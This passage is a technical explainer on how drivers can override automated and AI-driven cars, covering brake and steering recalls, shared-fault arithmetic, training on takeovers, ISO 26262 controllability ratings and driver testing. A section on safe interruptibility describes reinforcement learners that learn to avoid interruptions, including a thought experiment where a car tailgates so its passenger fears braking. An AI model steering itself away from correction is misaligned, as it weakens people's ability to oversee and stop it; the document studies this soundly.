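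NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) covers 11,469 Volvo plug-in hybrids and electric cars whose brakes could fail. If the driver coasted downhill for at least 90 seconds without touching the brake pedal, in a mode that slows the car with its electric motor, pressing the pedal afterwards could produce no brake pressure. The fault also affected the automatic brake support functions, and the driver got no advance warning. Volvo knew of three accidents, none with injuries. A faulty software change caused the problem, so the pedal evidently relied on software to apply the brakes.

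None of these faults was in an AI component. An earlier NHTSA study reviewed recalls of cars from model years 2002 to 2015 and found none directly attributable to lane keeping or lane centring, but few of those cars had such systems. It warned that faults in the ordinary steering and brakes could affect lane keeping and lane centring. Such faults still occur. In November 2026 Honda recalled 14,648 Acura ZDX cars because wrongly configured brake software could reduce or release brake pressure at low speed, according to Dealership Guy (2026).

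### When two channels share a fault

The usual protection is a second channel, a separate path for the command with its own sensors, computer and motor. Suppose each channel fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ in an hour of driving. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour with probability p² = 10⁻⁸.

Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a software error or a voltage drop. The probability that both fail becomes

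βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 1%, the first term is 10⁻⁶ and the second is slightly below 10⁻⁸. The total is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher than the assumption of independence suggests. For a fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, the difference looks like this:

| Shared failures (β) | Probability per hour that both fail | Double failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 |
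| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 44 |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 404 |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,003 |

Adding a third channel barely helps if the shared cause disables that one too, because the extra channel only reduces the chance that all of them fail independently. Better parts also help less than they would if failures were independent. If p falls to 10⁻⁶ and β stays at 1%, both channels fail with probability 10⁻⁸, which is ten thousand times the independent figure of 10⁻¹². Once the channels are fairly reliable, engineers gain more by finding what the channels have in common than by adding channels or improving parts.

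The 2014 Infiniti Q50 had a shared cause of this kind, because its mechanical steering backup depended on the same software as its electric steering. The car steered by wire, but a clutch could reconnect the steering wheel to the steering gear if the computers failed, as Digital Trends' *That’s not what you want to see* explains. VehicleFlaws' *Recall 13V588000* reproduces a recall notice stating that, at freezing temperatures, one version of the software could disable the electric steering and also delay the mechanical backup. Infiniti (2013) put the number of affected cars at about 23 and blamed an error in a software update.

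A second Q50 recall concerned a fault that a backup would not necessarily correct. Infiniti told owners in a letter that low battery voltage at start-up and a large steering angle while parked could together make the software miscalculate the steering ratio. The wheels still turned when the driver steered, but by a different amount than usual. A warning lamp came on and the steering wheel sat visibly off centre, so an observant driver could notice the fault before setting off.

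Backups can also fail unnoticed, because drivers rarely need them. Suppose again that each channel fails with probability 10⁻⁴ per hour, and that the car tests its backup only once every 100 hours. The backup is then broken about 0.5% of the time, so the main channel fails without a working backup about 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, roughly fifty times the 10⁻⁸ rate. Testing the backup every time the car starts removes most of this extra risk.

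### Keeping a fault from spreading

A steering motor that pushes the wrong way is more dangerous than one that stops. A torque limit helps by keeping the motor weaker than the driver. But if the limit is applied only in the lane-centring software, a fault in the steering controller further along the path can still command full torque. The limit should therefore be applied as close to the motor as possible, with a separate circuit to check it. However, a motor weak enough for the driver to overpower cannot hold the car in a sharp bend.

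A watchdog is a timer that protects against a computer hanging. The control program must reset it at short intervals, say every 10 milliseconds. If 30 milliseconds pass without a reset, the watchdog restarts the computer or hands over to a backup. A car at 20 m/s travels only 0.6 metres in that time, but if the computer then needs half a second to restart, the car travels another 10 metres. A watchdog does not detect a wrong steering angle if the program keeps resetting the timer on schedule.

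Engineers catch wrong values by comparing several sources. If two sensors disagree, the computer can detect that one is wrong but not which. The 737 MAX's redesigned software can stay off in that case, because pilots can fly without it. A steer-by-wire car can't switch its steering off, so it needs a third sensor or some other way to identify the faulty one. Efficient Design, an engineering website, describes a typical layout with three angle sensors at each end, two processors, two power supplies, two communication links and two rack motors, either of which can steer the car alone.

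Such a design is fail-operational, which means it keeps working after a fault, whereas a fail-safe design only has to switch off harmlessly. Lane centring in a car with a steering shaft can be fail-safe because the driver can still steer, but steer-by-wire cannot. If the car begins a stop as soon as one channel fails, the other only has to last until the car is stationary. In the Level 3 example at 130 km/h, that took 19 seconds from the transition demand. The second channel is very unlikely to fail independently in that time, although a shared cause would still disable both at once.

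International guidance on steer-by-wire systems is recent and incomplete. ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* (2026) covers manual steering with the driver's hands on the wheel, but not hands-free or fully automated driving, where the driver may have to take the steering back from an AI component.

Duplicate hardware also gives little protection against errors in the AI component. Two computers that run the same trained network on the same camera image will make the same mistake, so β is close to 100% for these errors. A supervisor in a Simplex design should therefore work differently from the component it checks.

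### Malicious commands and blocked links

An override has priority by design, so an intruder who can forge an override command gains that priority. A false stop command sent to a whole fleet could block a city's streets, and a false steering command could kill someone. ISO/IEC list security among the causes of the out of control state. A common protection is for the car to accept only commands with a valid digital signature and to reject commands that someone has recorded and sent again.

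These checks can also block a genuine override, for example when a certificate has expired or the car's clock is wrong. How strict a check is should therefore depend on how much harm a false command could do. A request to stay parked is fairly harmless, but remote steering at motorway speed may be too dangerous to offer at all. Most of the US robotaxi companies have ruled out remote driving.

Signing a command doesn't help if the command never arrives, and interference or a tunnel can block a radio link. If the control centre sends the car a short message several times a second, the car can detect a lost link and stop safely when the messages cease, without needing to receive a stop command. However, anyone who can block the link can also stop the car, so this arrangement suits a slow shuttle better than a truck on a motorway. A brake pedal with a hydraulic connection avoids both problems,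 but only if someone is in the driver's seat to press it.

### Errors with no outward sign

A driver can use a working control only after realising that something is wrong. Older software often has states that a dashboard can display, such as "lane lines lost". ISO/IEC recommend that designers give a system meaningful states that qualified people can observe, for instance through logs. This is hard with a large neural network, because it may have no internal value that corresponds to "wrong about the barrier".

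*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2026) describes an end-to-end model with about 140 million parameters that drives production cars in China under human supervision. Ten times a second, it proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds, gives each a confidence score and follows the highest-scoring one. The car might be able to warn the driver whenever that score is low.

But such scores may only show how the paths compare with each other. A common way to convert scores s into confidences is to divide e^s for each path by the sum of e^s over all paths. Three paths that score 2, 1 and 0 then get confidences of 67%, 24% and 9%. If every score drops by 10 because all three paths lead into a wall, the confidences stay the same. A separate monitor can look for other signs of danger, but it also misses some of them.

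A half-correct response can mislead a driver more than no response. In one of Ren and colleagues' simulated scenes, a pedestrian walked into the car's path, the model braked at only about 2.5 m/s², and the car hit the pedestrian. A driver who felt that braking would reasonably conclude that the car had detected the pedestrian, and might wait too long before braking harder.

### How interventions become training data

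Most end-to-end driving models start with imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. For each recorded moment, the model outputs a path. The training program measures how far this path is from the one the person drove, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the distance.

The recordings contain mostly good driving, so a model that drifts off course may never have learned how to get back. If a model has a 0.01% chance of drifting off course in each step of a tenth of a second and never recovers, it spends on average about 0.0001 × 600²/2 = 18 of the 600 steps in a minute off course, compared with 0.06 for a model that recovers within a single step.

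A method called DAgger addresses this by having an expert label the situations the model itself gets into. In a variant, HG-DAgger, a person takes over when the model goes wrong, and the correction becomes a new training example. Drivers of production cars create similar examples whenever they override the system, at little extra cost to the manufacturer.

A model trained on these examples can learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when an obstacle comes into view, and the driver waits two seconds for the car to react before braking. The recorded path includes those two seconds, so a model that imitates it learns to continue for 40 metres before braking. Drivers also take over when nothing is wrong, and a model that imitates them can become less likely to make a good manoeuvre. Many takeovers have little to do with danger. In the logs that Ren and colleagues used,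 35.8% of the problems concerned navigation, such as missing a right turn.

To fix this, they built better training examples from the same logs, which contained 11,162 takeovers from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. For each moment in the six seconds before a takeover, they created versions of the driver's correction that began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. They added the model's own 32 paths and random variations of them. A second network then scored all the candidates. It had been trained to give higher scores to paths close to good human driving and lower scores to recorded paths that ended in a takeover. In about a third of cases, a candidate scored clearly higher than the recorded path and replaced it in the training data.

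The retrained models were tested in 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from other real takeovers. A run succeeded if the model produced valid paths and the car didn't hit anything, including kerbs.

| Situation | Before retraining | Direct imitation | Improved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with traffic oncoming | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
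| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Drivers' interventions contain useful information, since even direct imitation raised the overall success rate. Correcting the timing of the interventions helped more. But when the researchers removed the restrictions on replacing recorded paths, 78% of the examples changed and success fell by about two percentage points. The simulated traffic followed its recorded movements and didn't react to the car. All the scenes also came from takeovers, so the test could not detect any errors that retraining had introduced in ordinary driving.

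*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addressed late corrections differently. The researchers trained a vision-language-action model, which produces a written explanation as well as a driving command. In their simulator, a rule-based expert took over when, for example, it predicted a collision within one second. A model trained only on what follows such a takeover gets examples of the right response only when the danger is already close, so it keeps thin safety margins. The researchers therefore also used the second before each takeover. They had no correct driving commands for that second, so they taught the model to produce written instructions, such as an early warning to stop.

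Together with further training by trial and error in reconstructed scenes, this raised the driving score by 4.93 points over the baseline model, to 89.72. The average time to collision rose by 11.76%. But unlike real drivers, the expert had perfect information about the simulated world and intervened by fixed rules.

Records of interventions also need to show who was driving. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related fields, recommends recording the model's proposed action separately from the action the machine carried out. Otherwise, a trip that a driver rescued may look like a success for the model. The survey also distinguishes between getting out of danger and showing how to finish the task. A driver who brakes to a stop behind a badly parked lorry has prevented a crash but hasn't shown the model how to get past the lorry. A model that imitates only the braking may learn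 to stop and stay there.

### When an update changes a familiar car

Drivers receive a retrained model as a software update, and a model that is better overall can still be worse in some situations. In the table above, direct imitation improved the overall result but did slightly worse when another vehicle cut in. The percentages for those scenes correspond to 208 successes out of 245, down from 213. The drop of five could easily be chance, but it is a net figure, so the update may have fixed some scenes and spoiled others.

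Drivers learn where their car makes mistakes, so an update that moves those mistakes can make overrides less reliable. The driver in Mountain View had apparently corrected the steering on earlier trips past the same gore. Suppose a car makes ten errors a month at places its driver knows, and the driver misses 5% of them. After an update it makes only three, but at unfamiliar places, where the driver misses 30%. Uncorrected errors rise from 0.5 to 0.9 a month, even though the software makes 70% fewer errors. The driver will probably learn the new weak points eventually, unless another update changes them first.

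An update can also damage a part it was not supposed to affect. NHTSA traced the Volvo brake fault to an over-the-air update meant to fix the rearview camera. Volvo received the first report on 13 May 2025, reproduced the fault on 11 June and warned owners the next day. By 15 July, about 1,000 of the cars still had not downloaded the correction. Fast updates help when a fault is dangerous, but they can also spread a new fault before anyone finds it.

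A draft of ISO/PAS 8800 groups retraining with revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, so it treats a retrained model as needing new checks. TS 8200 has separate requirements for systems that keep learning while in use. Whenever an update changes the steering or brakes, the manufacturer should at least retest the override and tell drivers where the car now behaves differently.

### Can a system learn to avoid interruptions?

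In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions earn the most. If being overridden reduces its reward, it may learn to avoid situations where people override it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to prevent this. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

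Their definition of safe interruptibility requires that interruptions have no lasting effect on what the system learns. After many interruptions, it should still come to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Two classic rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both store a value Q for each action a in each state s. After an action earns reward r and leads to a new state s′, they move the stored value towards a target:

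Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q of any action in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken in s′)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

One of the proofs uses a small example that translates to driving. A car can stay on the main road and earn 0.9 per step, or take a shortcut and earn 1 per step. A supervisor sometimes forces a car on the shortcut back to the main road, and that step earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying on the main road is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and an uninterrupted shortcut is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

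Suppose the car has learned these values and the supervisor starts to interrupt half the time. On the shortcut, continuing has a stored value of 2, and returning to the main road has a value of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. When the car enters the shortcut, Q-learning always uses the value of the better action, so its target remains 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa has the same target when the supervisor doesn't interrupt, but a target of 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 when the supervisor does. Its average target is 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 for staying on the main road, so the car learns to stay there, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change corrects this. Their "Safe Sarsa" calculates the target from an action the system would have chosen itself, even if the interruption forced a different one.

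The proof requires conditions that a car on a public road cannot meet. The system must try every action in every state infinitely often, and it must be able to get from any state to any other, which is impossible after a fatal crash. The system also sometimes ignores an interruption so that it can keep exploring. Under one permitted schedule, it obeys with probability 1 − 1/ln(t) at step t, so after a million steps it would still ignore about 7% of interruptions. It would ignore fewer under other schedules, but a brake pedal that fails even once in a thousand presses would be unacceptable.

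The result also doesn't settle the question for the methods developers now use. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the system's behaviour directly instead of learning a value for each action, can easily be made safe in this sense. Gao and colleagues use such a method in their reinforcement learning step.

This problem hardly arises in most cars on the road. A model that the manufacturer has frozen after training doesn't change when the driver turns the wheel, so it cannot learn to avoid the driver's next correction. Orseau and Armstrong note that one can train a system first and make it interruptible afterwards. The problem arises when the system keeps learning while people interrupt it. A manufacturer that repeatedly retrains its fleet on takeovers creates a slow version of this feedback loop, in which each update is one learning step.

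*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes how such a loop could go wrong with two cars on a narrow road. Both earn rewards for arriving quickly and lose a little for following too closely. The passenger in the front car often takes over to brake, but not when the rear car is so close that braking might cause a collision. The rear car therefore learns to follow too closely, because this keeps both cars moving. The front car's brake pedal still works, but the passenger is afraid to use it. Using a safe learning rule in each car separately does not prevent this.

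The example is a thought experiment and doesn't show that a real fleet has learned such behaviour. The researchers proved that cars which see only their own actions can avoid the problem if they receive a signal that marks interruptions and discard the affected experiences in a particular way. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias, so deleting every takeover from the logs is not equally safe.

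A more immediate risk is that developers treat a falling number of takeovers as proof of better driving. Ren and colleagues trained their scoring network to give lower scores to paths that led to a takeover, which makes sense when the driver was right to intervene. But a driver may leave the car in control because it is driving well or because the driver trusts it too much. On Volvo's test track, some drivers hit the obstacle without intervening. If developers had logged only takeovers for training, those drives would have counted as successes.

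## How is it shown that an override will work?

Before selling a car, a manufacturer has to show that a driver can correct it when it goes wrong. This requires evidence about both the machine and the driver. Engineers can test a switch or a steering motor thousands of times, but they can surprise each test driver only once, so evidence about drivers is much scarcer.

### How the driver's ability sets the design requirement

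ISO 26262 treats the driver's reaction as part of the car's protection. For each hazardous event, such as lane centring that steers the car off a fast road, analysts rate severity, exposure and driver controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), and exposure from E0 (practically never) to E4 (on almost every drive). The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.

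| Class | Share of people who can usually avoid the harm | Level at S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone | No ASIL needed |
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | D |

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the wording for C2, which covers other road users as well as drivers. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) reproduce the full table in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. For classes of 1 and above, the sum of the three class numbers gives the level, where 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Moving a hazard from C3 to C1 lowers the requirement by two levels, the same reduction as if the dangerous situation arose a few times a year instead of on almost every drive.

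A lower ASIL saves money. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) give software testing as an example in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*. The standard highly recommends two methods only at the higher levels: deliberately injecting faults at ASIL D, and comparing the code with its design model at ASIL C and D. They write that the industry is always under pressure to assign lower levels to keep development costs down. Assuming a more capable driver can lower the level at no cost to the manufacturer.

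Becker and colleagues, who worked for NHTSA, applied the method to a generic lane-centring system. At Level 2 they rated each hazard twice, once for a driver who is paying attention and once for a driver who isn't:

| Hazard | Attentive driver | Inattentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering | B | D |
| Too much steering | D | D |
| Unexpected switch-off | B | D |
| Faulty handover between driver and system | B | D |
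| Interference with other vehicle systems | B | D |

On a fast road with severity S3 and exposure E4, an ASIL B rating corresponds to controllability C1, so these ratings imply that at least 99% of attentive drivers would avoid harm. On Volvo's test track, only 55 of 76 drivers (72%) avoided the obstacle, although nearly all of them were looking at it, and that result would correspond to C3. The Volvo test concerned a limit of the system rather than a malfunction, so ISO 26262 does not strictly apply, but a driver can't tell the two apart.

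Faulty handover includes cases where the system fails to switch off when the driver asks. A safety rating of B seems too low for this if the motor is stronger than the driver, who then cannot steer. The rating makes sense if something else limits the motor's torque. Becker and colleagues mention a limit of about 3 N·m as one way to let the driver overpower the motor. The manufacturer then has to develop that limit to a high safety level, because the low rating for everything else depends on it.

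### How many drivers a test needs

The most direct evidence for a controllability class comes from letting ordinary drivers experience the fault and counting how many cope. If a share p of all drivers can control it, the chance that n randomly chosen drivers all succeed is pⁿ. For 20 drivers, this chance falls to 5% when p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861. If all 20 succeed, the manufacturer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at least 86% of drivers would. To support a claim of p, the number of successes needed without a single failure is

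n = ln 0.05 / ln p

The test needs 29 drivers for the 90% boundary and 299 for the 99% boundary. If one driver fails, the numbers rise to 46 and 473.

The usual test has 20 drivers. The number goes back to the RESPONSE projects, in which European car makers and their partners worked out how to develop driver assistance. According to ACEA's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), the first project proposed a code, the second settled its requirements, and RESPONSE 3 delivered it in October 2006. That was five years before the first edition of ISO 26262. The code offers three routes to a final proof of controllability: a panel of experts, a test with "naive subjects", or a direct recommendation by the development team. In the driver test, according to *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability of Advanced Driver Assistance* by Galaske, Farid and Bengler,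 all 20 participants must meet a criterion that the testers set beforehand to prove C2.

Under the code, about 85% therefore counts as proof of a class that starts at 90%. The 86% is a deliberately pessimistic bound, so this is less careless than it sounds. If the true share were 96.6%, all 20 drivers would succeed in half of such tests. But a manufacturer that wants to show 90% with the usual confidence needs only nine more drivers, a small expense in developing a car.

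The next table gives the chance of passing each test without a failure:

| True share who cope | 20 drivers | 29 drivers | 299 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 12% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 36% | 23% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 82% | 75% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 97% | 74% |

The 20-driver test is good at catching serious problems. If 72% of drivers can cope, as on Volvo's track, the chance of passing is about 1 in 600. But a system that 95% of drivers can control belongs in C2 and will still fail the test about two times in three. The manufacturer will be tempted to change a detail and test again. With three attempts, a system that 85% of drivers can control has an 11% chance of passing at least once, so a safety case should report the failed tests too.

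Twenty drivers who each go through three faults do not count as 60 drivers, because a slow driver is likely to be slow each time. For C1, the test is hardly practical. Galaske and colleagues write that studies with ordinary drivers can realistically prove only the 90% level.

### Using a physical limit instead

Engineers can avoid repeating large driver studies by finding out once how strong a disturbance drivers can correct, then measuring whether a fault stays below that limit. Ellims and Monkhouse (2012), in *Agonising Over ASILS*, applied this method to electric motors built into the wheels. If one motor fails, the car starts to turn, much as it does in a gust of wind. Earlier studies found that drivers correct such a turn within about 0.2 seconds, and one on wind gusts found a limit of about 2.5 degrees per second at 150 km/h.

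At 41.7 m/s (150 km/h), a steady turn of 2.5 degrees per second accelerates the car sideways at 41.7 × 0.0436 ≈ 1.8 m/s². The car is 0.23 metres off its path after half a second and about 2 metres off after 1.5 seconds. The limit is therefore reasonable if the driver reacts by reflex, but not if the driver first has to work out what is wrong.

Ellims and Monkhouse injected 89 faults into a test vehicle, and the drivers' reaction times were consistent with a reflex of under half a second. Reaction times did not differ between large and small faults. Drivers who experience one fault after another soon expect the next, so the measured times may be shorter than an ordinary driver's, though expecting a fault would shorten a reflex less than it would shorten a decision that takes thought.

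This is why the type of error matters so much. A sudden pull on the wheel triggers a response that every driver has practised. If the AI component fails to brake, the driver feels no movement that would trigger a reflex. Ellims and Monkhouse cite braking reaction times from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds. Proof that drivers can correct a steering fault is therefore very weak evidence that they can respond in time when the AI misses an obstacle.

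### What test drivers know and feel

A simulator lets testers repeat a dangerous situation exactly, but the simulated situation differs from the real one. The BMW simulator that Galaske and colleagues used showed the driver a 210-degree picture but didn't move. The driver could see the car turn but not feel it, which probably slows the reflex. Drivers also know that they can't get hurt in a simulator, so they may react more calmly or less urgently than on a road. The simulator could therefore make drivers' reactions look either better or worse than they would be on a road.

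On a test track, drivers feel the car's real motion, and testers need not let anyone crash. They can count a failure if the driver has not acted by the last moment when braking or steering could still prevent a collision. In a BMW study, *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues took drivers onto public roads. Public roads are the most realistic setting for studying ordinary use, but testers cannot responsibly steer the car towards a barrier there.

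Expecting a fault is a more serious problem, because it biases the result toward success. Suppose 80% of surprised drivers can control a fault, compared with 97% of drivers who are waiting for one. The chance that all 20 drivers in a test succeed is then 1% if they are surprised and 54% if they are waiting for the fault. Adding participants would give a more precise estimate for drivers who expect the fault, but it would not remove the bias.

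Galaske and colleagues told participants the aim of their study and let them practise the takeover request. That was acceptable for comparing how people rate a situation, but it would not be for counting crashes. A better test is to give each driver one critical fault after a long, uneventful drive, without mentioning faults beforehand. Volvo's experiment came close to this, but the researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, so drivers who had not been told might have done worse.

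The code's expert panel avoids the expense but has a weakness. Galaske and colleagues compared 19 BMW employees who had worked on controllability assessments with 33 people who did not develop driver assistance. Everyone drove through four critical situations twice. In two of them, the steering pulled steadily to the right. In the other two, an obstacle blocked the road while the driver was doing a task on the car's screen, and oncoming traffic meant that only braking could prevent a collision. After each situation, the driver rated how disturbing it had been.

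The experts' ratings varied about as much as the other drivers' did, and the spread differed significantly in only one of the eight runs. Repetition affected both groups to a similar extent. The experts tended to judge the situations more severely, which helps find bad designs early, but a panel of five experts does not replace 20 drivers.

### Looking for ways the command can fail

Driver tests assume that the car does what the driver asks. To check this, engineers first need a list of ways in which it might not. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) produces one by taking each command in a system and asking in what situations it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out or to get its timing wrong. Applied to the command that releases the steering to the driver, the method gives cases like these:

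| Error in the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The driver turns the wheel but lane centring stays active |
| Given in the wrong situation | Lane centring switches off while the driver is reading |
| Given too late | The motor pulls left for another half second |
| Stopped too soon | Lane centring resumes while the driver is still steering round debris |
| Carried out wrongly | The display shows "off" but the motor still applies torque |

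Each row leads to a requirement that engineers can test, such as a maximum time between the driver's input and the release of the motor. The second row shows that an override can also be too easy to trigger. Becker and colleagues include it because a system that switches off when the driver is not paying attention leaves nobody steering the car.

To find such cases systematically, the analysts combined every condition that matters to the command. The driver may be asking the system to switch on, to switch off, or neither. Other vehicle systems may be making either request or none, and the driver may or may not be attentive. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations, and the analysts considered each type of error in all of them. Across six commands they found 48 unsafe actions, 22 of which concerned switching the system off or resuming manual steering.

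The method can find problems that a list of broken parts would miss, such as a situation that neither of two correctly working parts handles. But it does not give probabilities, and it covers only the situations that analysts think to include. For example, the analysis would cover an AI component that gives a wrong estimate of a lane line with high confidence only if somebody had added "lane estimate wrong" as a situation.

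### Breaking parts on purpose

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault deliberately and observe whether the override still works. Becker and colleagues propose tests in which a driver tries to switch lane centring off at 40 to 100 km/h while something else goes wrong:

- the driver cancels the turn signal at the same moment
- the computer fails to save its current operating mode
- the off switch has a short circuit or a broken wire
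- the signal from the steering-angle sensor drops out
- electromagnetic interference disturbs the switch or the pedal sensor

The car passes if it detects the fault and hands steering to the driver, or if it enters another suitable safe state. Combinations of faults matter because failures in two channels are rarely completely independent, as the arithmetic of shared faults showed.

In a second group of tests, the driver isn't attentive. The system must keep steering until the driver is ready, even if the engineers cut its power supply or delay the countdown on the dashboard. The sensor that monitors the driver is therefore part of the override, and the proposed tests expose it to temperatures below −20°F and above 130°F. Becker and colleagues left the required steering time "TBD" (to be determined) because it depends on how the car alerts and monitors its driver.

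One suggested test swaps the signals for the left and right lane markings, which comes close to a perception error. A manufacturer could also feed the steering controller a false lane line with high confidence, like the one in the Mountain View crash. This would test whether the driver can override a component that reports no problem, which a list of electrical faults does not cover.

### Approval tests and the ISO/IEC clauses

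For Level 3 lane keeping, United Nations Regulation 157 requires the technical service to review the manufacturer's safety documents and test the car on a track and on public roads. A useful test of the override would have to try steering inputs above and below the manufacturer's thresholds for force and duration. The off switch also needs testing with inputs that should and should not work, because it must resist accidental use, for example by requiring a double press.

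The time limits for takeovers, such as the 10 seconds before a minimum risk manoeuvre, are easy to check with a stopwatch. The car's hazard lights must come on when the manoeuvre begins. Once the car has stopped, it must not move off without manual input, and the driver must not be able to reactivate the system until they restart the engine.

The regulation's requirements for overrides and transition demands test the car, and none sets a minimum share of ordinary drivers who must take over successfully. A car could therefore meet every time limit even if many of its owners took over badly.

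Manufacturers increasingly replace some physical tests with simulations, and the simulations then need checking too. Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, and the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has an annex on judging whether a virtual test setup is credible.

The testing clause in the specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 applies to AI systems in general. It separates verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system meets the need in use. Verification includes functional and non-functional tests. In a car, a functional test could check that turning the wheel overrides lane centring, and a non-functional test could measure how quickly it does so and how much effort it takes. Under TS 8200, a transfer of control should also stay within reasonable limits of time and complexity, but each industry is left to set the numbers,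 as Regulation 157 does with its 10 seconds.

Validation under TS 8200 can also be retrospective. For cars, this means looking at what happened when real drivers intervened.

### What fleet records can and cannot show

Cars on the road produce far more overrides than any test or driver study, so they can establish a much lower limit on the failure rate. If drivers override a system 100,000 times and it never fails to respond, the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. For zero failures in n attempts, the bound is roughly 3/n. But most of these overrides will be gentle corrections on dry roads, so they may not reveal a fault that appears only during hard braking in the cold.

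Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to carry a data storage system that records how the driver and the system interacted. The driver can't activate lane keeping unless the recorder works, and if the recorder fails during a drive, the system must prompt the driver to take over. For research on overrides, the most valuable records would be driver inputs that had no effect, either because they were too weak or because the system suppressed them. Without these records, researchers can't tell from the log whether the threshold for an override is too high.

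Companies that test automated cars have often published disengagements, the occasions when the automation stopped controlling the car, usually as a number per distance driven. This number is a poor measure of safety. A company that tests on empty motorways will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in city centres. One test driver may take over at the first doubt and another only when a crash is close. The number also doesn't show whether anything would have gone wrong without the intervention.

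The number of disengagements a company reports can fall while safety gets worse. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors in a year and its drivers catch 95 of them. The company reports 95 disengagements. The next year the car makes 100 errors again, but the drivers have come to trust it and catch only 70. Disengagements fall by 26%, while uncorrected errors rise from 5 to 30.

A disengagement count also does not include every correction. In Mountain View in February 2018, the driver's correction appeared in the recorded steering angle as a turn of 1.3 degrees. If a turn that small leaves the system active, there is no disengagement to count.

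A company can make these records more useful in two ways. It can replay each disengagement in simulation to estimate what the car would have done next, as Volvo did with its emergency braking after the Tempe crash. It can also search the logs for near misses in which nobody intervened, because a count of disengagements omits these cases, where an override was most needed.

### Disagreement over controllability ratings

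Analysts often have to choose a controllability class before any of this evidence exists, and their choices are inconsistent. Khastgir and colleagues distinguish disagreement between experts from changes in one expert's ratings over time. They blame the standard, which gives sample tables but no method for deriving a rating. Ellims and Monkhouse make the same criticism. At S3 and E4, a disagreement between C1 and C2, or between C2 and C3, changes the ASIL by one level.

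Khastgir and colleagues suggest explicit rules that assign a class from measurable features of the situation. They tried this in a workshop with international experts and found less variation. The rules have to cover every case, or the experts go back to interpreting them. A second, independent team could check the first team's assumptions, but Khastgir and colleagues consider this too slow and expensive for the car industry. That objection is weak for an override, because a wrong rating affects the requirements for the whole system.

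Agreement would not make the ratings correct if they describe the wrong driver. ISO 26262 lets analysts assume a driver who is fit to drive and takes due care. Suppose 99.5% of attentive drivers can control a fault, but only 50% of inattentive ones. If a share q of drivers is inattentive when the fault occurs, the share who cope is

0.995(1 − q) + 0.5q

This drops below 99% when q exceeds 1%, and below 90% when q exceeds 19%. So a fault that is C1 for attentive drivers becomes C2 if just over 1% of drivers are looking at a phone. The operator in Tempe looked down 34% of the time. A q of 34% would give 83%, which is C3.

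NHTSA's researchers treat inattention at Level 2 as misuse that manufacturers should foresee. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the same hazard can need a different ASIL at a different level of automation. A manufacturer could fairly argue that its driver monitoring keeps q low, but the formula shows how good that monitoring must be to justify C1. Monitoring the driver's eyes also does not detect whether the driver expects the car to brake.

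At Levels 4 and 5 there may be no driver to rate. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 and chose C3 throughout. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (Shah and Ibarra, 2025) objects that this penalises parts unrelated to the automation. A part whose failure is rated S3, E3 and C1 in an ordinary car needs ASIL A, but in a driverless car the same failure is rated C3 and the part needs ASIL C. The manufacturer must either accept the extra cost or depart from the standard. Shah and Ibarra argue for a new definition of controllability that works with or without a driver and adds no hidden risks.

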